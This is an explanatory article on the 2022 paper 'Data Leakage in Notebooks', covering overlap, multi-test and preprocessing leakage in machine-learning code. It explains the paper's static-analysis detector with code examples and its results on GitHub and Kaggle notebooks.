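# Data Leakage in Notebooks: the 2022 study by Yang, Brower-Sinning, Lewis and Kästner

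## What train/test leakage is and the three kinds the paper looks for

In machine learning, data leakage occurs when the data used to score a model influences its training. Leakage tends to raise the score, so a leaky model can look accurate in development and then perform poorly in use. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning, Lewis and Kästner, 2022) treats leakage as a programming bug that software can find. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and its Software Engineering Institute, presented the paper at the automated software engineering conference ASE in October 2022. It defines the common kinds of leakage and describes a tool that detects them by static analysis, which examines code without running it. The tool flagged nearly 30% of the more than 100,000 public notebooks they tested. The paper ends with advice on organising model development so that test data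 stays out of training.

The paper studies Jupyter notebooks. The Jupyter project describes a notebook file as a linear sequence of cells, some holding code and its output, others holding explanatory text. Data scientists do much of their work in notebooks, where they load a table, try something, look at the result, and try something else.

In the simplest setup, each row of the table describes one case, such as a patient or an email. The columns hold the features of that case, and a label gives the answer the model should learn to predict. A model with enough freedom can memorise the rows. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, compares this to a lookup table: a cancer model could recognise every scan it was trained on and still be useless for a new patient. This failure is called overfitting, and it is why developers test a model on rows they did not use to train it.

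Developers usually have only one table of data, so they divide it. They fit the model on the training data. They use the validation data to choose between models or settings, and may score on it as often as they like. They use the test data once, for the final score. The same library functions compute the validation and test scores, so the two differ only in how the developer uses them. Data becomes validation data once a developer changes the model because of a score on it.

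Yang and colleagues require the training process to be entirely independent of the data used for evaluation, a strict standard they call non-interference. The process includes the choices people make, so someone who studies a chart of the whole table and then picks an algorithm has let the test rows influence the model, even if nothing in the code shows it. The documentation for scikit-learn, the Python library that many of these notebooks use, defines leakage somewhat more broadly, as the use of any information that would be unavailable at prediction time.

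### A pattern in random numbers

The paper opens with a short program that appears to predict coin flips. It generates 200 rows of 10,000 random features and gives each row a random label, 0 or 1. It then uses `SelectKBest` to keep the 25 features most strongly associated with the labels. After this selection, the program splits the rows into training and test sets, trains a classifier and scores it. The features are unrelated to the labels, so accuracy should be about 0.5, but the program reports 0.76.

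An accuracy of 0.76 is too far from 0.5 to be the result of an unlucky split. The splitting function sets aside a quarter of the rows by default, which is 50 here, so 0.76 means 38 correct answers. Guessing would get 25, give or take three or four.

The problem starts when `SelectKBest` chooses the columns. Each column is noise, but over only 200 rows its correlation with the labels typically differs from zero by about 1/√200, or 0.07. Among 10,000 columns, some differ by far more. `SelectKBest` keeps the 25 most strongly correlated columns, the top quarter of one percent, which begins about three standard deviations from zero, at a correlation of roughly 0.21. Because it measures the correlations over all 200 rows, they are, on average, as strong in the 50 future test rows as in the 150 training rows. The classifier therefore learns chance correlations from the training rows that also hold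 in the test rows.

Splitting the data before selecting columns removes the effect. The selection still picks 25 columns that happen to look predictive in the training rows, but they predict no better than chance in the test rows.

scikit-learn has nearly the same program in its documentation, along with the corrected version. There the score falls from 0.76 to 0.5 once the selection comes after the split. The current page uses a different classifier from the paper's, however. An older version of the scikit-learn page uses the paper's own, and its corrected score is 0.46, or 23 right out of 50, which is also what guessing looks like.

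This mistake has long been made in medical research, where studies have few patients and many measurements. *Molecular signatures from omics data*, a review from molecular biology, says it can produce error rates of zero even when the labels "case" and "control" are random. *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation* found, for features taken from medical images, that an upward bias in measured performance is more likely when there are more features per sample.

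The random-data program has preprocessing leakage, one of three kinds the paper's tool detects. The other two are overlap leakage and multi-test leakage. In the code below, `fit` learns from data, `transform` applies what `fit` learned, and `fit_resample` changes which rows the table contains.

### Overlap leakage

Overlap leakage occurs when rows used for evaluation, or rows made from them, are also in the training data. The simplest cause is using the wrong variable. In one of the paper's examples, a model trains on `X`, the whole table, instead of `X_train`. In *LeakageDetector 2.0*, Truong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the paper's tool to build an editor extension that makes this correction automatically. Kästner describes how overlap can also occur when a data scientist splits the rows at random and saves two files, then later repeats the random split but overwrites only the training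 file.

A subtler case, which Yang and colleagues found in a public notebook, involves SMOTE, a method for data in which one class is rare. SMOTE creates artificial rows of the rare class by blending real rows that resemble each other. Shortened further, the code is:

```python
X_new, y_new = SMOTE().fit_resample(X, y)
train, test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X_new, y_new)
rf = RandomForestClassifier().fit(train, y_train)
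```

The split looks correct, and no row need appear on both sides of it. But an artificial row can land in the training set while one of the real rows behind it lands in the test set, or the reverse, and the model then meets a near-copy of something it has already learned. The repair is to split first and to resample only the training rows:

```python
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X, y)
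X_new, y_new = SMOTE().fit_resample(X_train, y_train)
rf = RandomForestClassifier().fit(X_new, y_new)
```

The test set now also keeps its natural proportion of rare cases. *Common pitfalls and recommended practices*, the guide to imbalanced-learn, the library that provides SMOTE, lists losing that proportion as a separate problem with resampling too early, because the model will be used on unbalanced data.

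The guide also has a worked example on census data. Resampling the whole table first gives a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.724 in cross-validation, which repeats the split several times and averages the scores. The same models reach 0.698 on rows kept aside from the start. When only the training rows are resampled, the two figures are 0.732 and 0.727. This is weak evidence about SMOTE because the example uses undersampling, which discards rows of the common class instead of inventing new rows, and because the leaky cross-validation scores have a standard deviation of 0.042, which is larger than the 0.026 gap.

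### Multi-test leakage

Here the training rows can be perfectly clean. Multi-test leakage occurs when developers evaluate on the same data repeatedly and no untouched test data remains. The paper's example, again from a public notebook, tries two classifiers in a loop:

```python
for clf in (DecisionTreeClassifier(), Perceptron()):
    clf.fit(X_train, y_train)
    pred = clf.predict(X_test)
    score = metrics.accuracy_score(y_test, pred)
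```

If the developer now keeps the better classifier and reports its score, that score is biased upwards, because the classifier may have scored higher partly by luck. Suppose twenty classifiers would all be right 80% of the time on unlimited data, and each is tested on 100 rows. Chance moves each score by about four percentage points. If those errors were independent, the highest of the twenty scores would average about 87%. Errors on a shared test set are usually correlated, which makes the bias smaller, and with two classifiers it is small anyway.

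Comparing models this way is normal practice. What the notebook lacks is a further set of rows for the final score, so the repair is a three-way split, along the lines of the one that Kästner gives in his book:

```python
X_train, X_rest, y_train, y_rest = train_test_split(X, y, test_size=0.4)
X_val, X_test, y_val, y_test = train_test_split(X_rest, y_rest, test_size=0.5)
models = [DecisionTreeClassifier(), Perceptron()]
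best = max(models, key=lambda m: m.fit(X_train, y_train).score(X_val, y_val))
best.score(X_test, y_test)
```

If all of a notebook's test rows have already been used, repairing it takes new data, and editing the code isn't enough. *LeakageDetector* (AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of the extension by Truong and colleagues, offers an automatic fix that gives the reused test variable a new name at each use and leaves a note for the developer to load new data into it. Renaming the variable doesn't change the rows it holds, so the fix works only if the developer loads the new data.

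The problem is often harder to see than it is in the loop. Kästner describes a developer who tunes a model properly on validation data, scores it on the test data, is disappointed by the result, and then does another round of tuning and scores it on the test data again. The developer decided to continue because of the first test score, so the second score is no longer independent. If the developer overwrites the old cell, the finished notebook contains only one evaluation and looks correct.

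### Preprocessing leakage

Preprocessing leakage occurs when a transformation learned from evaluation rows as well as training rows shapes the training data. Feature selection in the random-data program is one such transformation. Another is rescaling a column by its largest and smallest values when one of those values belongs to a test row. The paper's notebook example comes from a spam filter, here slightly condensed:

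```python
words = CountVectorizer().fit(text)
counts = words.transform(text)
X = TfidfTransformer().fit_transform(counts)
train, test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X, spam, test_size=0.5)
```

`CountVectorizer` builds a vocabulary from the messages and gives each word a column of counts. `TfidfTransformer` then reduces the weight of words that occur in many messages. Both steps ran over all the messages, so the vocabulary contains words found only in test messages, and the numbers in every training row depend partly on how often a word occurs in the test half. The repair moves the split to the top:

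```python
text_train, text_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(text, spam, test_size=0.5)
words = CountVectorizer().fit(text_train)
weights = TfidfTransformer().fit(words.transform(text_train))
train = weights.transform(words.transform(text_train))
test = weights.transform(words.transform(text_test))
```

Words that occur only in the test messages are now ignored, just as a working spam filter has no column for a word that wasn't in its training messages. scikit-learn's rule is never to call `fit` on test data but to apply `transform` to it, because the model needs its inputs in the same form every time. The library's pipelines, which join preprocessing and model in one object, can enforce this rule.

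The effect of this kind of leakage varies a great deal. Yang and colleagues say that training and test rows often have such similar distributions that preprocessing them together barely changes the model. The random-data program, which they cite to show that knowing only the test data's distribution can cause substantial overfitting, is not quite the right example, because `SelectKBest` used the test rows' labels as well as their features. Counting words or rescaling a column uses no labels, so neither should be expected to cause a jump from 0.5 to 0.76.

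### What the paper leaves out

Yang and colleagues chose these three kinds because they are common and much discussed, and because a program can detect them without information about what the data means. Detecting two other well-known kinds requires that information.

In label leakage, a feature reveals the answer. AlOmar and colleagues mention a model that should predict yearly salary from various factors but has monthly salary among its columns. Kästner gives a less obvious case, in which models for cancer prognosis learned to read the scanner's ID number embedded in each image. Mobile scanners served patients who were too ill to move, so the number predicted cancer. Whether that even counts as leakage depends, in his view, on how people will use the model, and the code is the same either way. Relying on the number may be legitimate if the choice of scanner is known in production and the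 model is not meant to replace the judgement behind that choice.

The second omission is the wrong split of dependent rows. A random split assumes that rows are independent. Daily share prices are not, since a model trained on Monday's and Wednesday's prices can easily predict Tuesday's. Several scans of one patient are not independent either, since the model may learn to recognise the patient. The fix is to train on prices before some date and test on later ones, or to keep all of a patient's scans on one side of the split. But the line `train_test_split(X, y)` is correct if `X` holds unrelated customers and wrong if it holds daily prices, so someone has to know what the rows are to tell whether the split is right.

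## How the analysis finds leakage in code, step by step

The tool that Yang and colleagues built works out where each table in a notebook came from, what happened to it on the way, and which models trained on it or used it for evaluation. It then checks the result against three patterns, one for each kind of leakage. The paper explains the method on a short program that contains all three kinds:

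```python
from sklearn.feature_selection import SelectPercentile, chi2
from sklearn.linear_model import LinearRegression, Ridge
from sklearn.model_selection import train_test_split

X_0, y = load_data()
select = SelectPercentile(chi2, percentile=50)
select.fit(X_0, y)
X = select.transform(X_0)

lr, ridge = LinearRegression(), Ridge()
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X, y)
lr.fit(X_train, y_train)
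ridge.fit(X, y)

if lr.score(X_test, y_test) > ridge.score(X_test, y_test):
    final_model = lr
else:
    final_model = ridge
```

The program keeps the half of the columns most strongly associated with the labels, splits the rows, fits two kinds of linear model and keeps the one with the higher score. The paper's version would fail at its imports because it imports both regressions from the wrong module, `sklearn.model_selection`. It also unpacks the four outputs of the split in the wrong order and omits the labels that `chi2` needs. The code above is slightly condensed and corrects all three errors.

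### From Python to facts

The tool first breaks complicated statements into simple ones and renames variables so that each receives a value only once. Notebook code often reuses names. After `df = df.dropna()`, for instance, `df` refers to a different table from before. With a separate name for each table, the analysis can tell which one a later line uses.

Next, the tool must determine what type of object each variable holds, which programmers seldom specify in Python code. In the example, `select.fit` and `ridge.fit` look alike, but the first determines which columns to keep and the second trains a model. The tool gets the types from pyright, Microsoft's type checker for Python. It uses a customised version, according to *Data Leakage Spring 2025 Report* by Busold, Lee and colleagues (2025), students who adapted the tool for Visual Studio Code.

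The tool then writes what it has found as facts in Datalog, a logic programming language. A fact might state that data flows from `X_0` to `X`. A rule derives new facts from existing ones, and the Datalog engine applies the rules until they yield nothing new. One of the paper's rules, in Datalog's notation, would look like this:

```
RelData(a, b) :- DatasetFlow(a, b).
```

The analysis treats datasets `a` and `b` as related if data flows from `a` to `b`. Yang and colleagues chose Datalog to make the analysis easy to extend, and modelled its design on Doop, a framework for analysing Java programs.

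The first rules trace data through assignments and function calls, and identify aliases, which are different variables that refer to the same object. For example, `final_model` is another name for either `lr` or `ridge`. The analysis keeps both possibilities because only running the program would show which is correct. It also tracks the last two calls leading to a function, which helps it distinguish the training table from the test table when a notebook passes both through the same helper function.

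### Map, reduce and duplicate edges

Each step from one variable to another is an edge in a graph, and the tool labels the edges that matter for leakage. A map edge is a step that processes each row separately. Replacing missing values with zero is a map, and so is `select.transform(X_0)`, which drops the same columns from every row. A reduce edge is a step that combines several rows, such as taking the mean of a column. `select.fit` creates a reduce edge from `X_0` to `select`, because the choice of columns depends on all the rows.

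A reduce step can cause leakage because its result carries information about every row that went into it. Suppose a notebook computes the mean age over the whole table and uses it to fill in missing ages. The filling step handles each row separately, but the mean includes the test rows, so any training row filled with it depends on test data. To catch this, the analysis has to follow the mean from the reduce step to the training data. A reduce edge can therefore end in any variable, including a single number, while map and duplicate edges always lead from one dataset to another.

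A reduce step on training rows alone is fine, so the tool doesn't warn about a step just because it is labeled as a reduce. It also doesn't warn about filters, which only remove rows. Strictly, a filter can violate the paper's non-interference standard, since even the length of the remaining table may carry information. Yang and colleagues accept this because data scientists often remove rows, and warning about it would be of little use.

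A duplicate edge represents a step that creates new rows from old ones, as SMOTE does. After such a step, rows in the table depend on each other, so a random split can put related rows in both the training and test sets.

The labels come from lists the researchers wrote by hand. Using the official documentation of NumPy, pandas and scikit-learn, they marked which functions work row by row and which combine rows. They also listed the calls that train or evaluate models in scikit-learn, Keras and PyTorch. If a notebook trains its only model through some other library, the tool finds no training step and gives no warnings unless someone writes a list for that library.

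### Which datasets are related

The analysis never loads the data, so it cannot check which rows each table holds to determine whether a model was exposed to its test rows. Instead, it builds a relation called RelData, which pairs datasets that probably share rows or derive from one another. In the five rules below, D is the set of datasets, and DatasetFlow contains (a, b) if data flows from a to b through datasets alone.

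| Rule | If | Then | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| flow | a, b ∈ D and (a, b) ∈ DatasetFlow | (a, b) ∈ RelData | A dataset is related to whatever derives from it. |
| sym | (b, a) ∈ RelData | (a, b) ∈ RelData | The relation holds in both directions. |
| ref | a ∈ D | (a, a) ∈ RelData | Every dataset is related to itself. |
| map | (a, b) ∈ RelData, (a, c) ∈ RelData and (a, c) ∈ MapEdge | (b, c) ∈ RelData | If c is a row-by-row copy of a, it is related to everything related to a. |
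| dup | (src, a) ∈ DupEdge, (a, b) ∈ RelData and (a, c) ∈ RelData | (b, c) ∈ RelData | If a contains rows made from other rows, all datasets related to a are related to each other. |

In the example, the flow rule relates `X_train` and `X_test` to `X`, and to `X_0` further back. No rule relates `X_train` to `X_test`. By default, the analysis treats two datasets from one source as the two sides of a correct split, because in most notebooks they are. If sharing a source were enough to relate two datasets, every correct split would look like an overlap.

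The assumption fails for a line such as `a, b = o[:100], o[50:]`. Both slices contain the fifty rows from position 50 to 99, yet the analysis treats them as independent. Yang and colleagues consider this mistake very rare. Catching it would require either accepting more false warnings or running the code, and they judged neither worthwhile.

The map rule handles sources that were never split. If a developer normalises the whole table in two different ways, both results contain every row, so training on one and testing on the other is an overlap. The dup rule handles SMOTE. In the faulty notebook from the previous section, `X_new` comes from `X` through a duplicate edge, and the notebook then splits `X_new`, so the rule relates the two halves to each other. This would be wrong if the developer had kept each original row and everything made from it on the same side of the split, but the researchers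 assume that this is rare.

### Which data belongs to which model

The analysis identifies training and evaluation data by the calls that use them, such as `fit` and `predict`. A variable's name has no effect in the published method, although Busold and colleagues describe the tool as marking variables like `X_test` when they first appear.

Telling validation data from test data is harder, and even a human expert may have to guess what the developer intended. Yang and colleagues use a simple heuristic that classifies data as test data if the notebook evaluates a model on it once and as validation data if it does so repeatedly. An evaluation inside a loop counts as repeated, and so do two evaluations on the same or related data.

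This definition can mislabel test data as validation data, and the reverse. A developer may call `score` and then `predict` on the final test set to print two measures for the same model. The definition then counts the set as validation data, although nobody chose anything based on the first result. In Kästner's example of the overwritten cell, the reused data counts as test data because only one evaluation is left in the notebook.

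The analysis then groups each training dataset with the evaluations that follow it on the same model object, up to the next time the notebook trains that object. Each group has the form (m, d_tr, D_va, D_te): a model, its training data, its set of validation data and its set of test data. The example has two groups:

```
(lr,    X_train, {X_test}, ∅)
(ridge, X,       {X_test}, ∅)
```

Both models have `X_test` as validation data, because the program uses it twice. Neither has any test data.

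### The three leakage rules

The rule for overlap leakage compares a model's training data with everything used to evaluate it:

```
(m, d_tr, D_va, D_te) ∈ ModelData
(d_e, d_tr) ∈ RelData  for every d_e ∈ D_te ∪ D_va
⟹ overlap leakage for model m
```

The rule gives no warning for `lr` because `X_test` and `X_train` are unrelated. It reports overlap leakage for `ridge` because that model was trained on `X`, and `X_test` derives from `X`.

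Evaluation data includes validation data as well as test data, because validating a model on rows it has already seen doesn't help developers choose between models. The analysis gives a warning only if all of a model's evaluation data is related to its training data. Yang and colleagues say only that a model may have several evaluation datasets, but the rule has a practical benefit. Developers often print a model's score on its training data next to its test score to see how much it overfits, and every notebook that did this would get a warning if one related dataset were enough. However, the analysis misses overlapping evaluation datasets if the model is also evaluated on one independent dataset.

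The rule for preprocessing leakage looks for a reduce step between evaluation data and training data:

```
(m, d_tr, D_va, D_te) ∈ ModelData,  (s, t) ∈ ReduceEdge
d_e ∈ D_te ∪ D_va,  (d_e, s) ∈ RelData,  (t, d_tr) ∈ DataFlow
⟹ preprocessing leakage between d_tr and d_e, through the step from s to t
```

Here s is the dataset that goes into the reduce step and t is the result. The rule gives a warning when s is related to some evaluation data and t flows into the training data. DataFlow, unlike DatasetFlow, includes paths through any variable. In the example, s is `X_0` and t is `select`. `X_test` derives from `X_0`, and `select` determines the columns of `X`, from which `X_train` comes, so the rule reports preprocessing leakage for `lr`. It also reports leakage for `ridge`, which was trained on `X` directly.

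Multi-test leakage is a property of the whole notebook:

```
D_va ≠ ∅  for some (m, d_tr, D_va, D_te) ∈ ModelData
D_te = ∅  for every (m, d_tr, D_va, D_te) ∈ ModelData
⟹ multi-test leakage in the notebook
```

The example has validation data and no test data for either model, which produces the third warning.

Because the second condition covers every model, evaluating any one model on data used only once removes the warning for the entire notebook. Requiring test data for each model would be too strict, since a developer who properly compares ten models runs the final test only on the best one. But the lenient rule misses leakage when a developer picks the best of ten classifiers on one test set, then fits an unrelated model in the same notebook and scores it once. The analysis can even count a prediction for a single test case as test data, a mistake that Yang and colleagues found when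 they checked the tool's output by hand.

The printed rules seem to simplify the program in at least two places. Read literally, the overlap condition holds for a model with no evaluation data, because there is no data to violate it. The preprocessing rule would also flag a correct notebook that prints a training score, because the training rows would then count as evaluation data, they are related to the rows that went into `select.fit`, and `select` flows back into them. Training scores are common, yet the hand check turned up only one false warning of any kind, so the program probably has an exception that the printed rule lacks.

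### The repaired program

The repair moves the split ahead of the column selection, trains `ridge` on training rows only, and loads new data for the final score:

```python
X_0, y = load_data()
X_train_0, X_test_0, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X_0, y)
select = SelectPercentile(chi2, percentile=50)
select.fit(X_train_0, y_train)
X_train, X_test = select.transform(X_train_0), select.transform(X_test_0)

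lr, ridge = LinearRegression(), Ridge()
lr.fit(X_train, y_train)
ridge.fit(X_train, y_train)

if lr.score(X_test, y_test) > ridge.score(X_test, y_test):
    final_model = lr
else:
    final_model = ridge

X_test_new_0, y_test_new = load_test_data()
X_test_new = select.transform(X_test_new_0)
final_model.score(X_test_new, y_test_new)
```

Truong and colleagues show a separate fix for each leak. Their last listing transforms the new test data but passes the untransformed version to `score`, an error the code above avoids.

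The groups are now:

```
(lr,    X_train, {X_test}, {X_test_new})
(ridge, X_train, {X_test}, {X_test_new})
```

The program scores only one of the two models on the new data. Both groups include it because `final_model` could be either.

The reduce edge now starts at `X_train_0`, which is unrelated to `X_test` and `X_test_new`, so the preprocessing warning disappears. Information still passes legitimately from the training rows to `X_test` through `select`, which is why the flow rule follows only paths through datasets. If it also followed paths through `select`, `X_test` would be related to `X_train_0` and the correct program would get a preprocessing warning.

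`X_train` and `X_test` come from opposite sides of a split, so there is no overlap warning either. The analysis counts `X_test_new` as test data because the program uses it once, which removes the multi-test warning. `X_test` still counts as validation data.

The paper's account of the repaired program still lists `X` as the training data for `ridge`. This must be a leftover, since the accompanying text says that `ridge` should now use only training data. If `ridge` had trained on the whole table, the overlap rule would have missed it, because the rule requires both `X_test` and `X_test_new` to overlap with the training data, and only `X_test` would. The final score would still be unbiased, but the comparison that led to it would favour `ridge`.

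### Why the tool does not run the notebook

Most of these heuristics approximate information that could be recorded while the code runs. Systems for large-scale data processing can already track which original rows each result came from, which would make the overlapping slices `o[:100]` and `o[50:]` easy to catch. But this tracking requires changes to the data-processing libraries and works only if the whole notebook runs. Retraining the models can take a lot of computation. Public notebooks are often hard to run at all, which would have ruled out a study of 100,000 of them. The static analysis needs no data and takes a few seconds per notebook on average.

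A simpler check is to compare the finished training and test tables at run time. Deepchecks, a Python library that Yang and colleagues discuss, can look for test rows that also occur in the training data. It finds exact copies however they got there, including through code that a static analysis cannot follow. But an exact comparison would not link an artificial SMOTE row to the real rows it was generated from.

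Static analysis loses track of data that leaves the program. Suppose a notebook scales the whole table, saves it to a file, loads the file again and then splits it. The training data is still contaminated, but in the graph it starts at the file, with no path back to the scaling step, so the preprocessing rule doesn't detect the leakage. Saving a model and loading it again can break the link between training and evaluation in the same way. The analysis can also lose track of data when code generates or changes other code while running.

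Someone could therefore easily hide leakage on purpose. Yang and colleagues say that extra rules could cover some of these cases, but that an analysis strict enough to resist deliberate evasion would probably produce too many false warnings to be practical. They meant their tool to catch honest mistakes, whereas Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković designed theirs to prove that a notebook has no leakage. The latter tool runs in the notebook framework NBLyzer.

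## How reliable the warnings are and how common leakage was in public notebooks

The detection rules depend on hand-written lists and on guesses about how people write notebooks. Before using the tool to count leakage in public code, Yang and colleagues read 100 notebooks themselves and compared what they found with the tool's warnings.

### The hand-labelled sample

The researchers drew the 100 notebooks at random from their GitHub collection. One of them searched each notebook for leakage and then compared the result with the tool's warnings. A second researcher, a trained data scientist, helped resolve disagreements between the two, which led them to correct the labels of seven notebooks. In the final labels, 40 notebooks have leakage. Some have more than one kind, so there are 60 problems in all, counting each kind once per notebook.

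The tool could analyse only 94 of the notebooks, because the other six had syntax errors. Those 94 contain 59 of the problems. The tool gave 41 warnings, and 40 were right, a precision of 97.6%. It found only 40 of the 59 problems, a recall of 67.8%, so a notebook without a warning could easily still have leakage.

| Kind of leakage | Problems in all 100 notebooks | Warnings in the 94 analysed |
|---|---|---|
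| Preprocessing | 20 | 15 |
| Overlap | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-test | 32 | 19 |
| Total | 60 | 41 |

Recall was lowest for multi-test leakage, at most 61%, compared with at least 70% for preprocessing leakage and at least 75% for overlap leakage. The exact figures are unknown because the paper doesn't specify which type of leakage the one false warning was for.

Six of the 19 misses involved libraries that the tool doesn't support. If longer lists of library functions had caught all six, recall would have been 78%. In three other misses, the tool mistook a prediction on a single example for a final test. Three involved saving a model or loading it from a file, and in three the tool overlooked an evaluation. Wrongly inferred types caused two more, and errors in deciding which datasets are related caused the last two.

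The paper's introduction gives a different figure, an accuracy of 92.9%. The tool judged whether each of the 94 notebooks had each of the three kinds of leakage, and it got 262 of these 282 judgements right. Precision and recall are more informative here, because most of the correct answers are "no" and a program that never gave a warning would be right 223 times, or 79% of the time.

The precision and recall estimates both come from few cases. If the problems were independent of one another, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 87% to over 99% for precision and from about 55% to 78% for recall. Recall may also be too high, because the second author looked only at notebooks where the first author and the tool disagreed. Any leak they both missed was not counted, and the seven corrections show that even an expert gets some notebooks wrong.

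Later work on the tool hasn't tested these figures. AlOmar's and Truong's teams both accepted the published accuracy for their editor extensions, and each tried its extension on 31 files from the same labelled data. AlOmar's team described that data as the only public set of its kind.

Machine learning can also detect leakage. Alturayeif and Hassine (2025), in *Data leakage detection in machine learning code*, trained CodeBERT, a language model for code, on part of a set of 1,904 code snippets, 115 of which had leakage. The model reached a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.70. Judging by the scores, the test set had only about 25 leaky snippets. Each snippet is a single block of code, so the results don't cover leaks that run from one cell to another. An older GPT model, prompted with three examples with leakage and three without, had a precision of only 0.19.

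Yang and colleagues' tool is fast enough to use while writing code. It took an average of 3.23 seconds per notebook, including 2.20 seconds to infer types. It finished 92.78% of the GitHub notebooks within a five-minute limit, and nearly all the failures were notebooks with syntax errors.

### Leakage in 108,273 notebooks

To measure how common leakage was, Yang and colleagues collected all 280,994 notebooks from the 81,026 GitHub repositories created in September 2021 that contained any. They kept the 107,603 notebooks that use at least one of the three machine-learning libraries the tool supports. They had developed the tool on notebooks from earlier periods, not on any of these.

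The researchers added a small set from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. They took the 200 notebooks with the most votes and the 200 most recent, as of April 2022, from each of two competitions, *titanic* and *housing*. After the same filtering, 670 notebooks remained.

The table shows the percentage of notebooks with at least one warning of each kind. Lines of code and stars are averages, and the star count is for the repository that holds the notebook.

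| Group | Any kind | Multi-test | Preprocessing | Overlap | Notebooks | Stars | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, all | 29.6% | 18.5% | 12.3% | 6.5% | 107,603 | 1.1 | 410 |
| GitHub, assignments | 33.0% | 22.0% | 13.9% | 7.4% | 7,576 | 0.6 | 559 |
| GitHub, popular | 20.9% | 15.9% | 4.9% | 5.2% | 920 | 95.2 | 378 |
| GitHub, tutorials | 16.2% | 11.3% | 3.9% | 2.9% | 1,157 | 4.2 | 584 |
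| Kaggle, most votes | – | – | 56.1% | – | 312 | – | 851 |
| Kaggle, most recent | – | – | 55.8% | – | 358 | – | 504 |

The researchers counted a notebook as popular if its repository had at least ten stars. They found tutorials by searching for "this tutorial", and assignments by searching for "homework" and "assignment". These methods are rough, since "assignment" is also an ordinary programming term.

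Assignments, which are mostly written by beginners, had the highest rate of leakage warnings among the GitHub notebooks, at 33.0%. The rate was 20.9% for popular notebooks and 16.2% for tutorials. The tutorial rate is little more than half the overall rate, so Yang and colleagues understate the difference when they call these two groups slightly less likely to receive warnings. Even the tutorial rate is a concern, because people copy code from tutorials.

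Better practice may not explain the whole difference. The percentages cover every notebook in a group, whether or not it trains a model. If tutorials train fewer models, or only one each, they have fewer opportunities for leakage. The paper doesn't break down model training by group.

Popular notebooks had much less preprocessing leakage than notebooks overall (4.9% against 12.3%), but only a little less of the other two kinds. Preprocessing leakage most often came from scaling, computing means and standard deviations, and principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces many columns with a few combined ones. Among notebooks that scale their data, 32.9% had a preprocessing warning, compared with 13.4% of those that use PCA and 8.4% of those that compute a mean or standard deviation. In text data, the leakage usually came from counting or weighting words over the whole table, as in the spam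 filter described earlier.

The researchers also found that 35.0% of all models trained in the GitHub notebooks had no evaluation on independent test data. Most of these were scored only on validation data. For 8.0% of all trained models, every evaluation used data that overlapped with the training data.

In two Kaggle competitions, more than 55% of notebooks had preprocessing leakage, and the rate was no lower among the most popular notebooks than among the most recent. Competitors receive the training and test tables separately but often join them to preprocess them together. The researchers chose these competitions because the data need a lot of preprocessing, so the rate is weak evidence of how common leakage is on Kaggle as a whole. They didn't count the other two kinds of leakage there because competitors don't have the test labels.

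### How far apart the parts of a leak are

A leak is hard to spot by eye when its parts are far apart. For preprocessing leakage, the step that combined the rows was an average of 293 lines away from where the training data was used. A few very long notebooks can raise this average, but in more than half of the cases the distance was also over a fifth of the notebook's length.

For multi-test leakage, two evaluations on the same or related data were 255 lines apart on average, and in more than 30% of cases the distance exceeded a fifth of the notebook's length. Notebooks with this warning evaluated models on the same or related data in 4.4 places on average, so a reader has to remember which data each evaluation used. The reader often has to keep track of several models too, since 54.3% of the notebooks that train any model train more than one.

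### What the counts imply

The tool misses far more problems than it falsely reports, so 29.6% is probably too low. Yang and colleagues also say this but don't calculate a corrected figure. The following estimates are not in the paper but use only its numbers.

Adding the three kinds together gives 37.3 reported problems per 100 GitHub notebooks (12.3 + 6.5 + 18.5). If 97.6% of these are real, and they make up 67.8% of all real problems, the true number is

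37.3 × 0.976 / 0.678 ≈ 54 problems per 100 notebooks.

Given the confidence interval for recall above, the estimate of 54 problems per 100 notebooks has a range of roughly 46 to 66. One notebook can have up to three problems. Leaky notebooks in the labelled sample averaged 1.5 each, and at that ratio 54 problems would affect about 36 notebooks in 100. From the hand labels, the estimated share of leaky notebooks is 40%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

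The tool can only warn about leakage in notebooks that train a model with one of the three libraries it supports, and 65.3% of the GitHub notebooks do. It gave warnings for 29.6% of all the GitHub notebooks, which is about 45% of those in which it could have found leakage. Dividing the hand-labelled 40% by 65.3% would give 61%, but this is probably too high because the labellers also counted leakage in models from other libraries.

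Multi-test warnings are the most common and the most open to dispute. A developer may compare several models in a notebook and keep the final test data elsewhere. The tool then wrongly gives a warning, and the hand check might not catch the mistake, because the labellers were also working from the notebook. Without the multi-test warnings, 12.3% to 18.8% of the GitHub notebooks would still have a warning, depending on how often preprocessing and overlap leakage occur together.

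The analysis doesn't detect other reuse of test data, whether in a cell the developer later overwrote or across notebooks that share the same test rows.

Yang and colleagues didn't check each warning in the full collection. The error rates come from the GitHub sample, and the paper has no separate check for tutorials, popular notebooks or Kaggle. The collection also covers a single month of public repositories, which contain many exercises and experiments. Yang and colleagues warn against applying the results to private code or to projects spread over several notebooks. They don't describe removing duplicate notebooks, so if a whole class uploaded the same starter code, each copy would count.

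### Why another tool found so little on Kaggle

A different analysis of Kaggle notebooks found leakage in fewer than 1% of them. The analysis runs in NBLyzer, a framework that works out what could happen if a user ran a notebook's cells in various orders. In *Statically Detecting Data Leakages in Data Science Code*, Subotić, Bojanić and Stojić (2022) described an early version of the analysis and timed it on 2,211 notebooks. It took 41 milliseconds on average, but they didn't report how many leaks it found or how many of its warnings were correct.

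Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković published a version of the analysis with a mathematical basis in 2024 and extended it in 2025, in *Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning*. By their definition, a program has no leakage if changing any single input row can alter the training data or the test data, but never both. The analysis records which file, columns and range of rows each table comes from, and whether a step such as scaling has mixed the rows. It gives a warning if the training and test data share rows, or if they come from the same file and either has been through a mixing step.

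The researchers proved that this method misses no leakage in programs written in a small model language, but their program for real Python code has gaps. For example, it doesn't recognise when two variables refer to the same table, although the researchers found such assignments in only 0.5% of their notebooks.

Yang and colleagues ran the program on 2,111 notebooks from four Kaggle competitions, and four data scientists at Microsoft judged the warnings. Of 27 warnings, 25 were correct, a precision of 93%. Both false alarms arose because the program couldn't distinguish a harmless `fit_transform` from one that mixes rows.

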